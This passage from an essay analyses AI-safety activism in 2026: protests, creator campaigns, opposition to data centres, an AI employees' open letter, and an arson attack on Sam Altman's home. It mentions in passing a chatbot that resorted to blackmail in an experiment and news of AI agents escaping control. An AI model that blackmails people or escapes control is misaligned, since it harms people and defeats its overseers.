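Young people have also taken direct action. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours that August. Pull the Plug, which launched in January 2026, has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. Formosa Deportiva reports that some members interrupt industry events. One outburst at a conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram.

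ControlAI wants to reach a large audience without asking people to protest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator had 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley trains creators, who must devote 60% of what they publish during it to AI's effects on society.

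Working with online creators helps campaigners reach people, who are more likely to watch someone they already follow than a charity they have never heard of. But a high view count doesn't show that viewers are worried. One creator's video about a chatbot that resorted to blackmail in an experiment did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and then reached 10 million views. The people who clicked may just have been curious. Hank Green, who made a sponsored post with ControlAI for SciShow, himself leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is silly.

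### Residents against data centres

More than 800 American groups oppose data centres, though this count comes from a single tracker, Data Center Watch. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* describes the tracker as a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) reports that it counted 833 groups in 49 states in the first quarter of 2026, twice as many as before. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that the count reached 843 by the second quarter, with groups in every state except Hawaii.

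| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | | About $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The tracker's total of $198 billion for the first half of 2026 combines projects that residents stopped with those they only delayed, though headlines often call them all "blocked". Some projects might also have failed anyway, for lack of money or electricity. Residents have clearly delayed developers, but the total overstates what they have stopped.

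The value fell by almost half between the two quarters, while the number of groups hardly grew. But two quarters are too few to show a trend, and people showed no sign of apathy that July, when they held 142 protests in 42 states over one weekend. Thirty state legislatures have also adopted rules on where data centres can go or how much water and power they can use.

These residents can often see or measure what they are losing. In one case described by Tom's Hardware, a project secretly used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months, and the neighbours found out when their water pressure dropped. In Kramer and Brewer's experiments, group identity led people to take less from a shared pool mainly once they saw it shrinking. Residents can see this happening when their water pressure drops, but the public has no similar way to measure how close humanity is to losing control of AI.

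Some campaigners hope that people who organise over water and power bills will come to care about AI's wider risks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, who calls issues such as jobs and data centres "symptoms" and the unaccountable power of AI investors and executives the disease. John Sherman, who runs an organisation that warns the public about extinction, thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that subject. Miller likewise calls nearer risks a stepping stone. These are experienced people's opinions and don't measure whether anyone's views changed.

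The coalitions formed so far don't settle the question either. Marchers in San Francisco worried about local layoffs as well as superintelligence, but some may have had both worries before they joined any group. To show that joining changed people's concerns, researchers would need to ask residents about losing control of AI before and after they joined a data-centre campaign, and ask similar people at the same times in a town with no planned data centre.

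I expect distrust of AI companies to spread more easily than fear of extinction. A resident who catches a developer hiding its water use has seen how one company behaves, which could make her more receptive to warnings about others, but she has no new evidence about whether superhuman AI is possible. Her group may also disband once the council refuses the permit, as neighbours in York drifted apart after their flooded houses had dried out.

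### The employees' letter

The employees made a much more cautious demand than PauseAI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that AI systems may soon automate AI research and so advance faster than people can understand or control them. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

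*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 people had signed the open letter on the day of its launch, 28 July 2026. TheZvi, a blogger who supports the letter, counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. TheZvi argues that the letter's wording made this possible, because people could sign without endorsing a pause or any particular view of extinction.

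Some signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one from Google who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The article also reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, so it was not a purely spontaneous act by colleagues.

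Professional identity gives employees advantages that street protesters lack. Outsiders have reason to listen when the people who build a technology say it may get out of control. Employees can also refuse to work, although this letter did not threaten that. The list of signatories was public, so someone who would speak up only if her colleagues did could check whether they had. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another company, said the letter was valuable partly because it created common knowledge.

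Identity does not explain all of this, because signing took little effort. If an employee's signature is a hundred times as likely to prevent a disaster as the presence of the protester whose afternoon was worth 5 pence to them, signing is worth £5 even to a selfish employee, which easily justifies two minutes at a keyboard. Employees also ran little risk of annoying an employer whose leaders had signed. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

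Coxon gave up much more when he resigned in September, two months before his shares in the company were due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* Other employees had resigned with similar warnings, but his post reached more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. The post came after a summer of news about AI agents escaping control, which may explain why people paid attention to him and not to the others. Some readers still suspected a marketing stunt, so working for an AI company can make a person's warning less credible as well as more credible.

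By the autumn, the government's response had been limited. Understanding AI reported in September that AI safety was on the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Chinese officials, but the two sides did not seem close to a deal. It did not expect Congress to pass any AI law before the new year. Trump then said he wanted the companies to "self-police". Some company leaders had signalled that they might slow down voluntarily, especially if their rivals did the same. The employees had asked the government to help solve this coordination problem.

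### Towns, workplaces and humanity

| | Extinction campaigners | Data-centre opponents | AI company employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly strangers who join a new group | Residents of affected places | Staff of a few companies |
| Stake | Everyone's survival | Water, power bills, noise and land | Survival, but also their pay and careers |
| Demand | A pause or a ban | Stop or restrict local projects | Tools that would make slowing down possible |
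| Numbers | About 300 to 1,000 at the largest marches | 843 groups, size unknown | More than 1,200 signatures |
| Persistence | Since 2023, on little money | Tracked since 2023, still active in mid-2026 | One letter and occasional resignations |
| Results | Politicians' signatures and a parliamentary debate | Blocked and delayed projects, state rules | Support from two companies |

At first sight, existing groups have been far more successful than extinction campaigners. More employees signed on one day than came to any march for a pause. The campaigners have not stopped anyone from training a model, whereas residents have held protests in most American states and delayed projects worth billions.

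*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence article written from the perspective of Social Change Lab, argued that there was no mass movement over AI but that there had already been some resistance. Its examples include Hollywood writers and actors, who went on strike in 2023 through unions they already belonged to, and Google employees, whose walkouts over a military AI project led the company to withdraw from it.

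However, these groups differ in more than identity. Signing a letter is easier than marching. A council can refuse a permit within months, while an international treaty may take years, and its campaigners have no local official to lobby. Nobody has counted the towns with planned data centres and no opposition group, or the employees who saw the letter and did not sign it. The comparison fits the idea that existing groups mobilise more readily, but easier targets could explain most of the pattern.

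Campaigners seem to believe in organising through existing identities anyway. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, a form for a march planned for 5 December 2026, Pull The Plug asks people to choose a bloc, such as climate, trade union, student or LGBTQ+. Union, Christian and family organisations back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. The nuclear freeze campaign used churches and professional associations in a similar way. As with the freeze, an organisation's backing is weak evidence of how many of its members care.

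Humanity still has some use as a group, though. Marchers interviewed in November for Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about a danger to every human on the planet, rather than to Londoners or workers. But they had joined PauseAI, which offers a name, meetings and friends. They seem to see humanity as the group they want to protect and PauseAI as the group they act with. Social identity research on climate protest would lead us to expect much the same, since activists identify with their movement as well as with everyone it hopes to save.

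### Two marches a fortnight apart

People concerned about present harms from AI and people worried about extinction have often distrusted each other. The February march in London brought them together, and both PauseAI and Pull the Plug saw it as a step towards a broader movement. Nine months later, the two groups were organising separate marches in London, on 21 November and 5 December.

The placards at the first march warned of extinction. Pull the Plug's invitation to the second lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction. Pull the Plug's *About Us* says the group is not against AI but wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about it, whereas PauseAI campaigns for a particular decision. The groups also disagree about direct action. Separate marches may suit both groups, because each can recruit people who would avoid the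 other, but they make it harder to show politicians one large crowd.

Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit group concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for the opposing sides has polarised the field, and that AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not test this version of the distraction argument.

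### Doomers and parties

Activism over AI risk is not yet tied to one American party. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications boasts that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right agree with Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left on the issue. PauseAI UK deliberately avoids partisan language.

Its opponents have an interest in changing that. Super PACs, American fundraising committees that can spend unlimited sums on politics, have labelled AI safety campaigners "doomers" and accused them of holding back the country. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology. Trump has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Tom's Hardware. If Trump's supporters come to see these campaigners as an outgroup, a Republican farmer may find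 it harder to campaign with them, even if he agrees with them about data centres' water use.

Sanders is the most visible politician on the campaigners' side. He brings a large audience but could also make the cause look left-wing, a problem climate campaigners faced too. The unions in the Pro-Human coalition bring members and experience. The conservative organisations are probably valuable beyond their numbers, because they make it harder to associate the cause with one party.

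### The attack on Sam Altman's house

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives, and that the man had written about existential risk. He had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

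Many people outside the movement were less careful and posted jokes or praised the attacker, some under their own names. OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". One person's crime can therefore be used against thousands of peaceful campaigners, which gives them a practical as well as a moral reason to prevent violence.

In December 2025 a member of Stop AI vanished after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. An organiser later asked him at a press conference to get in touch, saying that the group was worried about him and that everyone could learn from past mistakes. The Center for AI Safety was stricter, although its case involved only words. It parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted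 the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down.

Transformer argues that a broader movement would make violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives. This is plausible, but the arrested man's case counts against it if he is guilty, because he had already found a peaceful group and a chat forum was not enough to hold him back. Perhaps a local branch whose members knew him would have noticed something. A larger movement would also spread the belief that everyone will die unless somebody acts, which can seem to justify almost anything. One attack is not enough evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

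### Crowds or officials

Campaigners also disagree about whether they need a mass movement. McCoy believes that Congress will regulate AI and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. He thinks good arguments will never match the industry's money unless they have voters behind them. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million, hundreds of times what PauseAI UK spends in a year.

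Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a mass movement could damage the cause of AI safety. He argues that safety advocates' best assets are their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. The demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, may be poor policy and may not address the risk of extinction. Leicht accepts that relying on insiders also has a drawback, because they understand the technology very differently from everyone else.

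The two approaches overlap. ControlAI sponsors videos and briefs members of Parliament. PauseAI UK marches, but it also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. In September 2026, on the day its supporters protested outside Downing Street, Britain's first secretary of state, Louise Haigh, told a trade union congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings". She spoke after weeks of alarming news, so we can't give the protest or the lobbying much credit for her remark.

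Talking to officials is probably a better use of time than protesting for a group that can bring out only a few hundred people. Its crowds are too small to frighten a government, and a well-informed volunteer can still change how an MP sees the subject. But an MP who signs a letter gives up very little. PauseAI UK is now campaigning for a law that would make AI developers liable for harm and has proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill. Those campaigns will test Leicht's view better, because politicians would have to write and pass laws that AI companies may spend a lot of money to stop.
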